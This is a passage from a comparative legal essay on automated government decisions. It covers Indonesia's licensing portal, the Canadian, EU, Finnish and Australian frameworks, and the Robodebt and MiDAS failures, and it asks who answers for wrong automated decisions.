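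Fee notices would satisfy almost any version of the no-discretion rule, but subsidy decisions often involve choosing between applicants. Austria also allows AI, whereas Finland requires a person to write the rules. The Austrian Constitutional Court would have to decide whether its 1980 ruling on municipal computing allows a system whose rules nobody wrote.

The Finnish business federation EK wants to amend the constitution. Demokraatti's *EK* (2026) reports that the federation thinks the rule on officials' liability needlessly restricts AI and proposes shifting more responsibility to managers and organisations. The article describes even routine, pre-programmed decisions as off limits, but this overlooks the 2023 reform. The law already permits such decisions, for example in the State Treasury's compensation scheme. The proposal would make more difference to machine learning, but it would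 have to overcome the committee's objection to holding a director-general responsible for decisions he or she does not control.

The small Finnish municipality of Humppila has given AI some of the tasks of its administrative director and technical director. Demokraatti's *Tutkinta käyntiin* (2026) reports that the deputy parliamentary ombudsman, Susanna Lindroos-Hovinheimo, will investigate which tasks these are and who is responsible for the results. She does not suspect misconduct. If the AI only prepares decisions for officials, the 2023 law on automated decisions does not apply. The justice ministry is also studying whether AI in administrative procedure needs new legislation, and its interim report is due by the end of 2026 (Oikeusministeriö, 2025).

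### Indonesia beside five European countries

Article 53(3) is closest to the Swedish rule, because both authorise automation across the whole of government in a few words. It is narrower in that it covers only applications that meet all the requirements, whereas a Swedish system can also refuse applications. Under a strict no-discretion position, the legislature would have to go through licensing field by field and decide which requirements a system can check. Indonesia could instead adopt the Finnish approach, in which each authority makes these decisions itself and publishes them.

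The German row below describes the general rule in section 35a, and the Indonesian row describes the Government Administration Law.

| Country | Authorised scope | Discretion | Named responsible body | Substitute for signature | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Applications that meet all requirements in the system | No rule | None for the system; the decision counts as the competent body's or official's | Attribution by law; no seal or code required | General objection procedure only |
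| Germany | Fields in which another legal provision permits automation | Not allowed, nor is a margin of assessment | None for the system; the issuing authority must be identifiable | None needed | General objection procedure, where available |
| Spain | Any act in an administrative procedure | No rule in Article 41 | Bodies for programming, supervision, quality control, audit and legal challenges | Electronic seal or verification code | Ordinary appeals, against the body named for this purpose |
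| Finland | Any final decision based on rules a person wrote in advance | An official must assess anything that needs case-by-case assessment | Named people for quality assurance, quality control and approval of the rules | Notice of automation and reference to the published deployment decision | Free request for rectification for individuals, which a person must handle |
| France | Individual decisions under rules the authority defines in advance, without sensitive data | No general ban; the authority must control and validate any change to the rules | The authority that controls the processing must be able to explain it | Notice that an algorithm produced the decision; signature rules are separate | A person must take part in deciding an administrative appeal |
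| Sweden | Any decision under the Administrative Procedure Act | No rule | None | None specified; the authority keeps a record of the decision | No special right; duty to correct obvious errors, and appeal to a court |

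## The case for supervising the system instead of each decision

A program can apply the wrong rule even when the law leaves no discretion. If OSS did not require the fire-safety certificate, an official reading the resulting licences one at a time might notice nothing wrong. Someone who compared the system's requirements with the law could find the mistake for all the licences at once.

Supporters of system-level control want oversight to focus mainly on how the system is designed, approved, tested and audited. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the government's legislation, warns in its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) that an automated system can make a large number of inaccurate decisions in a short time. Finland already applies part of this approach through its published decisions to deploy such systems. Some supporters go further and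 would require an authority to justify using a system at all.

### Green's proposal

Legislators often respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to oversee each decision. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded from earlier experiments that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them. Green also argues that the policies shift blame, because agency leaders and the company that built the system can hold the official who checks each result responsible for the system's errors.

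Green's example is a Black man in Detroit whom the police wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the companies behind the technology also blamed the officers. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated better. But the chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

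Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to write a report before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. It would first have to show that safeguards could make the use acceptable, which he thinks is impossible for facial recognition by the police. The agency would then assess how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. An algorithm counts as trustworthy if tests on the actual task show that it is accurate and fair, and if outsiders can examine its code, data and how its developers built it. The tests would be stricter when an error could do more harm.

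| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, alone or with limited supervision | Officials decide; the algorithm may help if research shows a benefit |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | Officials decide; the algorithm may help if research shows a benefit | Officials decide alone |

If officials will work with the algorithm, the agency must also test how they perform together. Green suggests laboratory experiments, first with ordinary people and then with the officials who would use the system, followed by monitoring once it is in use. An agency could not offer staff supervision as a safeguard unless it could show that its staff catch the algorithm's errors.

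The agency would then publish the report and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model for cities is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where since 2018 departments have needed the city council's permission for surveillance technology. National agencies could instead use the American procedure for making regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, invites comments and explains how the final version takes account of them.

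The need for discretion would not prevent the government from automating a warehouse licence that depends on three documents, but Green would also ask whether the data were reliable. If the fire service's register were full of expired certificates, officials would have to keep making the decisions themselves until someone corrected it. Publishing the draft list of requirements would also help, because a fire inspector could point out that the certificate was missing from the list before OSS issued any licences.

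The approval stage is less convincing. A city council can judge whether it wants cameras in the streets, but it may lack the expertise to find a faulty condition among several hundred form fields. Experiments for every minor permit would also cost more than they were worth, which is presumably why Green limits his proposal to high-stakes uses. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention of ADM* (2026) recommends formal, fail-safe oversight for high-risk processing and allows lighter arrangements elsewhere. Both approaches require an authority to have a way to measure the risk.

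### Canada's impact score

Canada measures it with a questionnaire. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019, has been compulsory for new systems since April 2020, and covers systems that support decisions as well as those that make them. Mabkhout (2026) explains in *Directive* that it is an instruction within the government. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that approves departments' spending, can withhold money from a department that ignores it, but the directive gives people outside the government no means of enforcing it.

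A department completes the questionnaire when it begins to design a system and again before the system goes into use, and it must publish the final result. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 65 questions about risk are worth up to 169 points. The data account for 55 of these and the effects on people and the environment for 52. Another 41 questions, about consultation and safeguards, are worth up to 77 points. If the department earns at least 80 percent of those, it may deduct 15 percent from its risk score. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level:

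- level I, little or no impact: up to 25 percent
- level II, moderate impact: 26 to 50 percent
- level III, high impact: 51 to 75 percent
- level IV, very high impact: 76 percent or more

Suppose a Canadian department licenses warehouses for dangerous goods and uses software to estimate the risk at each site. The department's answers give the system a risk score of 90, which is 53 percent of the maximum and puts it at level III. If the department also earns 62 of the 77 points for safeguards, it passes the 80 percent threshold and deducts 13.5 points from the risk score. The remaining 76.5 points are 45 percent of the maximum, so the system drops to level II. With 61 points for safeguards, it would stay at level III.

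That one point would determine whether an official has to make the final decision. The table follows the April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision | The system may decide | The system may decide | A human | A human |
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
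| Notice to the people concerned | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Notice and a published description of the system |
| Explanation | General explanation of common results | Individual explanation of each refusal or regulatory action | Same as level II | Same as level II |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
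| Approval of the system | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

The government amended the directive in June 2025 to make systems more transparent and senior officials more accountable, so the lower levels may now involve more duties than the table shows. The consultation draft, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), proposed notices and approval by an assistant deputy minister even at level I. Mabkhout reports that the 2025 version still requires a human to make the final decision at levels III and IV, but objects that it does nothing to stop that person from deferring to the system.

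Canada's threshold depends on impact, whereas Germany's general rule depends on discretion. A Canadian department could therefore automate a minor decision that requires some judgement, but would need an official for a serious one.

The department scores its own system, and someone who does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because the department gets no credit for a measure it cannot confirm. But for questions about risk, it means that a department that knows little about its system may get a lower impact level than one that has studied its system carefully. Expert review could correct this, but level I requires none, and a contracted company may do the review at the higher levels.

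### What the directive leaves out

Rule-based systems can fall under the directive, but only if they assist or replace human judgement. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* excludes systems that apply straightforward criteria from a statute or regulation, such as a minimum age of 18. A system that licensed warehouses based on three documents named in a regulation could be exempt from the impact assessment. Many of the decisions that Article 53(3) allows OSS to make could also be exempt.

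The exclusion is reasonable if the program contains the same rule as the law. But nobody can be sure of that without checking, and an omitted certificate is the kind of error that a review before deployment should find. The exclusion also applies however serious the consequences are. A program that refused someone a benefit because of a clear age limit could fall outside the directive even if the benefit were the person's only income.

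The directive covers about 97 federal institutions. It does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes, or systems that predate April 2020 unless a department has since changed them significantly.

Compliance is hard to measure. Mabkhout found 32 published assessments in 2026, while the government's register of AI listed more than 400 systems from 42 institutions. The register includes projects still under consideration and systems that make no decisions about anyone, so these figures do not show that departments ignored the directive in more than 90 percent of cases. But The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* counted 18 assessments in spring 2024, so departments published only about 14 more in two years. Mabkhout concludes that the directive has had a fairly limited effect so far.

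### Algorithm registers

A register could reveal which systems have not been assessed only if it lists them. The Canadian government does not claim that its register is complete. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, officials assembled an early version from existing sources, such as published impact assessments, access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions. A system that did not appear in any of these sources could easily be missing.

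The Dutch Algorithm Register may also be incomplete, because an entry appears only if an authority submits one. Surveys of AI in Dutch public bodies can't be used to check it for gaps, since they include experiments and the register also covers rule-based systems. An entry is good evidence that a system exists, but a resident who finds none still has to ask the city whether a program decided her application, because a missing entry proves very little.

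A register's accuracy matters as much as its coverage. Utrecht's entry on parking permits lists as a risk something that is the city's normal practice. An auditor who compared the entry with the actual procedure would notice this, but a register alone does not require anyone to make the comparison.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses a list of purposes instead of a score. Annex III classifies AI systems as high-risk if authorities use them to decide on public benefits, assess asylum applications or do certain kinds of police work, among other purposes. Ordinary business licences are not on the list. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk.

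The company or authority that develops the system, called the provider, must do much of the work, including testing the system, documenting it and managing its risks. Under Article 26, a public body that uses a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also register its use of the system and tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them.

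Before using most Annex III systems, a public body must also assess their effect on fundamental rights under Article 27. The assessment describes how and how often the body will use the system, which groups it could harm, who will oversee it and what the body will do if harm occurs. This resembles Green's report, but the body sends the results to a supervisory authority instead of seeking an elected body's approval, and it does not have to prove by experiment that its overseers can catch errors. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that authorities should continuously test whether human control works, because ineffective control may leave the people affected worse off.

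Many systems that decide without an official probably fall outside the Act. Its definition of AI requires a system to infer from its input how to produce an output, and the preamble excludes systems that only follow rules that people wrote. Haarlem's decision tree appears to be such a system, and Finnish law allows automated decisions only by systems of roughly this kind. The boundary is not always clear, since the preamble counts some systems that reason from encoded knowledge as AI. Still, a simple program that refused benefits to thousands of people because of a badly written rule could be exempt from the Act's duties, while a learned system that made fewer mistakes would have to comply.

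The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, 2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). The Article 27 assessment was also expected to move to December 2027, according to a source published before the amendment passed (Agent Liability EU, 2026). A European authority can therefore use a high-risk system for another year before most of these duties apply, although the GDPR and national administrative law already do.

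### Australia after the Royal Commission

In July 2023 an Australian Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported on the Robodebt welfare scheme and recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services and a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The government accepted all the commission's recommendations at least in principle, but it promised only to consider legislation and an audit body, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*.

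More than three years later, parliament has not passed a general law. *Use of automated decision-making by government* (Attorney-General's Department, 2024) reports that officials found 46 instances of legislation that authorise automated decisions, some with detailed safeguards and some with none. The department consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025. In July 2026 the government announced that the attorney-general would lead the development of a framework (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*).

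Parliament has enacted a much narrower requirement. From 10 December 2026, privacy policies must include key details about the use of automated decisions, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Automated Decision Making* (2025). People will learn from this that a system exists, but the requirement does not oblige anyone to test it.

For new legislation, the drafters' guidance requires express statutory authority for a system that makes administrative decisions, and Senate committees examine whether a bill would automate discretionary ones. These checks come before the law takes effect and concern the power to automate. A committee can find a clause too broad, but it will not find programming errors, because the system has not been built yet.

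They also do not prevent the government from proposing broad powers. Santow and Sacher (2026), of the Human Technology Institute in Sydney, criticised a disability insurance bill that would allow automated decisions with few safeguards. They wanted the bill to specify which decisions are safe to automate and to add effective oversight and review.

On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill to implement both of the Royal Commission's recommendations. According to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026), it would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review across the federal government. Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026) reports that the government was unlikely to support the bill because it was still consulting on its own framework. Australia thus remains closer to its old approach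 of separate provisions for individual systems than to the one the Royal Commission recommended.

### Indonesia's draft rules on AI

Indonesia has been preparing two sets of AI rules, a national roadmap and a code of ethics. The government missed its 2025 target for issuing them, and ministries were to write their own guidelines once the roadmap was out (Juwita, 2025, *AI rules pushed to 2026 as Indonesian government charts next move*). In late July 2026, the draft presidential regulation was awaiting the president's approval, and the government planned a separate AI law afterwards (MLex, 2026, *Indonesia to pursue AI law after presidential regulation lays groundwork*).

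These rules may do little for decisions under Article 53(3). The ethics draft of January 2026 is particularly relevant to businesses that develop, supply or operate AI (Mondaq, 2026). It also gives ministries and agencies responsibilities, including building social justice and national unity into algorithms, according to Fitrianggraeni and Putri. A licensing official could agree with both values and still not know whether the portal should check a fire-safety certificate against the issuer's register. If the final text covers only AI, it may not apply to a portal that compares documents with a fixed list.

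The rules on electronic government are a more promising basis. One of them, Presidential Regulation 95 of 2018, provides for audits of government applications, infrastructure and security. Such an audit could establish that OSS works as its designers intended. To find the missing certificate, the auditors would also need to compare the requirements in the system with those in the law, preferably together with someone from the licensing authority. Indonesia could add that step without waiting for an AI law.

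Proposals for "algorithmic due process" focus on the people affected. The term usually means that people should learn that a system decided their case, receive an explanation and have a real chance to contest the result. Green, citing the American lawyer Danielle Citron, notes that automated decisions often deny people all three. In Indonesia, Bimasakti's proposed website for deemed approvals would provide a small part of this, because applicants it rejected would have a remedy. A similar rule for Article 53(3) would have to cover a company whose valid certificate does not fit the form and a neighbour who never applied for anything.

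### A remedy for the person harmed

Critics object that a well-audited system can still wrong an individual, and that an audit does not give that person a benefit or a permit. An authority may be satisfied with a program that makes 99 percent of its decisions correctly, but an applicant in the other 1 percent needs someone to change the result. Canada's directive requires departments to tell people about existing ways to challenge a decision, but Mabkhout points out that the directive itself creates no remedy. If a department skips its impact assessment, a senior official will probably face consequences, but the directive gives the applicant no redress.

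Since November 2025, a compulsory tool has calculated funding for Australian aged care recipients from information that human assessors collect, and the ombudsman has been investigating complaints about it, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. An opinion article about automated assessments in The New Daily (2026) reports that even a tribunal can only order another assessment, after which the system decides again. If the fault is in the formula rather than the information, another assessment will not correct it.

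Supporters can reply that individual remedies are incomplete too, because they help only people who notice an error and complain. Suppose a program wrongly refuses 1,000 applications and 20 applicants appeal. The appeals may correct those 20 decisions, but a duty to repair the rule and reopen earlier cases would reach the other 980. System-level records also make appeals easier to win, since an applicant who knows which rule the program applied can show why it was wrong.

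The reply works only if the two kinds of control are connected. Canada's 2024 draft proposed that departments record complaints and staff overrides, then use those records to correct the system. Finland goes further by combining a duty to repair faulty procedures with an individual's right to have a person reconsider the decision. Without that right, an applicant who proved the rule wrong could still have to wait for the software to be updated.

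## Wrong decisions and who answered for them

Before a computer can apply a statute, someone has to turn its words into fields, values and conditions. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), two Dutch scholars of public administration, described the consequences in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*. Officials handling Dutch student grants and traffic fines had once judged each file. Later they filled in screens that guided them, and eventually they hardly saw individual cases. Bovens and Zouridis argued that discretion had moved from these officials to the lawyers, analysts and programmers who designed the system and settled the meaning of each term for everyone.

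Administrative law has few rules for the people who design these systems. A statute may require an official to hear an applicant before refusing a grant, but it rarely regulates how a project team chooses the register that will provide the applicant's income data.

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the American law professor Danielle Citron also objected that programmers who misinterpret a rule in effect adopt a new one without the publication and public comments that American agencies normally need. Her main example is Colorado's benefits system, into which programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules. Some denied public health cover to patients with breast or cervical cancer by applying income limits that were not in the law.

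Public comment might have led a patients' group to notice those limits in time, though it could not have made them lawful. Publication helps less when officials go ahead with a program they already know may be unlawful, as happened in Australia.

### Robodebt's arithmetic

Australia's Department of Human Services piloted Robodebt in 2015 to recover benefits from people who had earned more than they reported, and extended the online version nationwide in September 2016. The law based benefits on a person's actual income in each fortnight, but the tax office's data often contained only one annual figure from the employer. The department divided that figure evenly among the fortnights, a method known as income averaging.

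Suppose a student earns A$2,600 a fortnight for ten fortnights. She then studies for the other sixteen fortnights of the year, earns nothing and receives a benefit of A$600 a fortnight. Under a simplified version of the benefit rules, a recipient can earn A$300 a fortnight without losing any benefit and loses 50 cents of benefit for every dollar above that.

| Each fortnight on benefit | Actual income | Averaged income |
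|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Income above the free amount | A$0 | A$700 |
| Benefit due | A$600 | A$250 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$350 |

Her employer reported A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. Over sixteen fortnights the apparent overpayment comes to A$5,600, and a 10 percent penalty raises the demand to A$6,160. She reported her income correctly every time and owes nothing. If the employer had given the exact dates of her job, averaging would have put the money in the right ten fortnights, but employers only had to specify the financial year.

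The method works for someone who earns the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, who analysed it for the Royal Commission, points out in Austaxpolicy that many benefit recipients don't, especially students, whose academic year does not match the tax year.

Before Robodebt, officials had long averaged income "as a last resort", according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme. They first looked for better evidence, usually by contacting the recipient and seeking information from others, such as employers. Two of the officials who developed Robodebt, Jason Ryman and Scott Britton, honestly believed that automatic averaging was no different in principle.

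The department kept the same formula, which makes their belief understandable, but dropped the search that used to come before it. Officials had reviewed about 20,000 files a year, according to the Royal Commission's overview in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Robodebt began with 866,857 possible overpayments and left recipients to disprove them.

Many people could not produce their old payslips. The department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months, but the scheme went back about five years. The department deliberately left its compliance team's telephone number out of the letters so that people would respond online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of recipients made contact. People whose letters went to an old address therefore often ended up with an averaged debt, which the department could recover from their current benefits or a tax refund.

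### The legal advice

The Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy, while Human Services made the payments. In November 2014, lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. According to the Law Society Journal, the Royal Commission found no evidence that this advice reached Human Services at the time. But in a document sent in February 2015, Human Services told ministers that Social Services thought the scheme would need a change in the law.

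The proposal that went to cabinet a few weeks later did not mention averaging. It said that no legislation was necessary and that the method of assessing income would not change. Cabinet's expenditure committee approved it on 25 March 2015. Parliament could have refused to authorise averaging, particularly because the change would have applied to benefits people had received years earlier.

Outside scrutiny did not stop the scheme either. After public criticism in late 2016, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined it. In April 2017 he concluded that it complied with the law, but an official had misled his investigators. This is a serious problem for the argument that authorities should supervise systems instead of individual decisions, because an auditor who depends on the agency for information can approve an unlawful program.

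The scheme continued until shortly after the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. That November the Federal Court made orders in a case brought by Deanna Amato. The government had consented to the orders, as BTW Media notes, so the court did not hold a contested trial to decide whether Robodebt was lawful, though news reports often describe the orders as a ruling that it was unlawful.

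### What the government repaid

When Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved the first class action settlement in 2021, he put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them had paid a total of A$751 million. *Robodebt*, a page by the Australian political party The Greens, puts the number of people affected at 453,000. It also cites the Royal Commission's conclusion that the scheme cost the government A$565 million overall. Ministers had expected the package that included the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

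The New Daily (2023) reports the first settlement as A$1.2 billion. Most of that was refunds of people's own money and cancelled debts. The additional payment was A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation.

The applicants' lawyers appealed against that settlement in September 2024, after the Royal Commission uncovered evidence that was not available when the court approved it. A year later the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, and the Federal Court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. SBS reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share the money, an average of A$3,800 each.

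Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says claimants who choose a fixed sum should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027. Those who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, twelve years after the online system began. The government will also pay A$13.5 million towards the applicants' legal costs and up to A$60 million to administer the settlement.

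### The people responsible for Robodebt

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations and, in a sealed chapter, referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. In March 2026, the anti-corruption commission reported that two of them, Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct.

Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, told Social Services officers in February 2015 that the revised proposal would not involve averaging. He deleted the reference to averaging from the draft and added an assurance that the assessment of income would not change. Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, misled the Ombudsman in 2017. She supported the claim that the scheme was lawful, although she knew Human Services had broken its promise not to use averaging.

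Neither Withnell's nor Wilson's case will go to prosecutors. Much of what they admitted to the National Anti-Corruption Commission is inadmissible in a criminal trial, and the remaining evidence was too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Both had already retired from the public service.

The commission cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who was social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister. His budget submission contained 51 proposals, and the commission accepted that he had relied on his department's assurance about legislation and on summaries from the finance department, as ministers normally do. It distinguished a minister's formal responsibility for a proposal from a personal failing. That is a reasonable basis for deciding whether someone was corrupt, but it means the minister who took an unlawful scheme to cabinet answered for it only politically.

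The Royal Commission had judged the officials more harshly. It thought nobody closely involved could credibly have believed that the proposal no longer required legislation. The later investigation found that several Social Services officers knew by 25 March 2015 that averaging remained, but had come to accept Human Services' view that it was lawful. If that is right, Robodebt resulted more from ordinary legal error and less from deception than the corruption findings suggest.

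The Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees standards in the federal workforce, applied a lower threshold than the one for corruption. In 2024 it found that twelve current and former officials had breached the code of conduct, including Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, who had both headed Human Services. The commission could not penalise people who had already left.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission made both corruption findings for lies about the scheme, told to colleagues and to the Ombudsman. It found no official corrupt for sending people false debts. It attributes Withnell's conduct partly to an impossible timetable, pressure from a superior and his branch's "profound ignorance of social security law". It suggests that any such proposal to cabinet should include a written opinion from an independent lawyer. Attaching the opinion matters because in 2014 a department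 had obtained legal advice that cabinet never saw.

### MiDAS and automatic findings of fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The system compared what claimants had reported with information from employers. Like Robodebt, it could spread a person's earnings evenly over a period, in this case three months, making it look as though they had worked while receiving unemployment benefit.

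MiDAS went further than Robodebt because it could also determine that a person had committed fraud. When it detected a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. The claimant had ten days to reply, but many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking after finding work. If no answer arrived, the system could make a finding of fraud without any official considering the case.

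Fraud requires intent, which employers' records do not show. The program instead relied on things it could detect, such as a mismatch or a missed deadline. The penalty could be four times the overpayment, so a claimant who had supposedly received US$1,000 too much could owe US$5,000 before interest. The agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

The agency stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings in 2015 and later reviewed those it had already issued. In an initial group of 22,427 cases, it reversed 20,965, or 93 percent. People usually quote this figure, although the group was not a random sample. By the time the review ended in 2017, the agency had examined 40,195 findings that the system made alone and reversed about 85 percent of them. It also reversed 44 percent of 22,589 findings in which staff had taken some part.

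These rates measure wrong findings of fraud. Some of the people wrongly accused may still have been overpaid by mistake, and the agency could have reclaimed that money without a penalty. Even so, the review leaves little doubt that the system was unfit to decide whether people had been dishonest.

Grant Bauserman and other claimants sued the agency in 2015 after it seized their money. Their case, *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, reached the Michigan Supreme Court twice. The state argued, among other things, that the claimants had missed the deadline for giving notice of their claim, and that they could not get damages from the state for a breach of its constitution. In 2019 the court held that the notice period began when the agency seized the money, not when it sent its letter about fraud. In July 2022 it ruled 4–3 that people could seek damages for a violation of their right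 to due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure before the state takes someone's property.

The state agreed to a US$20 million settlement three months later, and a court gave final approval in January 2024. The claimants had spent most of seven years establishing that they could sue. The agency had by then refunded money to many people, but a refund does not compensate someone for a bankruptcy or a job lost because of a fraud record.

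### When the law changes and the program does not

A correct program can become unlawful if the law changes and the program does not. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules under which Australian jobseekers can lose benefits if they miss appointments or do not meet other obligations. Until April 2022, the law required the decision-maker to cancel payments in certain cases. Parliament then gave the decision-maker a choice, so someone had to consider the jobseeker's circumstances.

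Nobody changed the software to allow for the new discretion. Between April 2022 and July 2024 it cancelled the payments of 964 jobseekers without anyone considering whether it should. Some of them might have lost their payments anyway.

The number is small compared with Robodebt, and the agencies did not set out to avoid the law, so the case is more useful as a warning for ordinary administration. An official can start applying a new statute the morning after receiving a circular about it, but a program needs a specification, new code and testing. If the system isn't ready when the law takes effect, the safe course is to switch off the affected function and let staff decide, even if that creates a backlog.

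Indonesia's licensing rules change often enough that OSS could also issue licences under outdated rules. Suppose a new regulation requires warehouses to obtain a drainage certificate from 1 January, but OSS does not require one until March. A company that applies without one in February meets every requirement in the system and receives a licence that the regulation forbids.

### Responsibility under Indonesian law

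Under Articles 12 to 14 of the Government Administration Law, whoever holds the licensing power is responsible if that licence causes harm, even if another body's portal caused the error. The law's definitions of delegation and mandate, as compiled by Norvitasari and colleagues, also cover *tanggung gugat* (liability to legal claims), so a mayor who has fully delegated warehouse licensing should no longer be the correct defendant.

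These articles identify who must answer for the decision, but not who pays for the damage. When the state itself loses money, who pays depends on Article 20.

Suppose a ministry's portal pays small businesses a subsidy of 20 million rupiah each, and the programmers forget to exclude businesses that have already received it. The portal pays 5,000 businesses twice, and the state loses 100 billion rupiah. The government's internal auditors can reach one of three findings: no error, an administrative error, or an administrative error that caused a state financial loss. In the last case, the money must be returned to the treasury within ten working days after the auditors publish their result.

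Under Article 20(5), the agency must repay the loss if the error did not involve an abuse of power; under Article 20(6), the official must repay it if it did. In April 2026 the Constitutional Court changed the wording of both paragraphs in ruling 66/PUU-XXIV/2026. The phrase "state loss" now means "state financial loss" (Yandriza, 2026, *Rekonstruksi Unsur Kerugian Keuangan Negara dalam Pertanggungjawaban Pidana Korupsi*).

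Eight petitioners had challenged provisions on disputes over powers and on auditors' findings, according to the Constitutional Court of Indonesia's *Challenging the Phrase “State Financial Loss” in the Government Administration Law* (2026). The ruling only brings the fifth and sixth paragraphs of Article 20 into line with the second and fourth, which already referred to financial losses, and it keeps the division between agency and official.

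It could still matter for automatic licences. Article 16 of the same law lists state finances, state assets and the environment separately. If an automatic licence allowed a company to damage a public forest, the company might argue that no financial loss had occurred. But the practical difference may be small, because Indonesia's State Finance Law defines state finances broadly enough to include public property.

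### When nobody abused a power

In the subsidy example the programmers were careless, but nobody was dishonest or stood to gain, so Article 20 seems to make the agency pay. There are good reasons for this. An official who risked personal ruin over an honest mistake might refuse to approve anything, and the 2014 law aims to protect officials as well as citizens. The case for protecting officials is even stronger when they never saw the application.

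A ministry gets most of its money from the treasury. If it repays 100 billion rupiah from its own budget, the state has moved money between two of its accounts, and the businesses keep the second subsidy unless someone recovers it. Collecting from 5,000 recipients within ten working days is hardly realistic. The rule might still make the ministry more careful if the repayment reduced what it could spend, but not if parliament replaced the money.

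The definition of abuse is also a problem because it does not mention knowledge or intent. Under Article 17, exceeding one's power is a form of abuse, and under Article 18, an official exceeds a power by making a decision contrary to legislation. The second subsidy payments broke the subsidy rules, and Article 53(3) attributes the payments to the competent official. Read literally, these provisions could mean that the official abused a power through payments they knew nothing about and must personally repay all of them.

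A court should reject that reading. Most administrative errors breach some piece of legislation, so almost every error would become an abuse, and Article 20(5) would cover very little. A better reading is that Article 53(3) makes the decision the official's but doesn't make the official responsible for someone else's fault. The official would then be personally liable only for something he or she did or neglected, such as ignoring a warning that the portal was paying businesses twice. The text doesn't make this distinction, however, so an official facing a bill for 100 billion rupiah couldn't be sure that a court would accept it.

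Article 21 offers some protection by allowing a government body or official to ask the State Administrative Court to determine whether an abuse of power occurred. The court must rule within 21 working days. An appeal court has another 21, and its ruling is final. These periods are short for a dispute about software, because judges may need the specification, the code and the record of changes to establish whether an official knew about a fault. No provision requires the agency to keep these records in a usable form.

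Article 20 also protects the treasury rather than the public. Under a similar rule, Australian auditors looking only for losses would have had no reason to object to Robodebt while it was bringing in A$751 million, because the loss appeared only when the government had to repay the money. An Indonesian company that lost a contract because OSS wrongly blocked its application gets nothing from Article 20, since the state lost no money. Article 7 requires officials to notify people of harmful decisions within ten working days, which is difficult if no official knows the decision exists.

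A duty to repair the program, such as Finland's, would be more useful in such cases than another rule about who repays. Finland also names quality controllers, whom an investigator can question about what they knew and did.

### The software supplier

A private company that builds a government portal falls outside this scheme because it is neither a government body nor an official, so it cannot receive the licensing power or the responsibility attached to it. Article 20 charges losses to an agency or an official. To recover anything from the company, the agency would normally have to rely on their contract.

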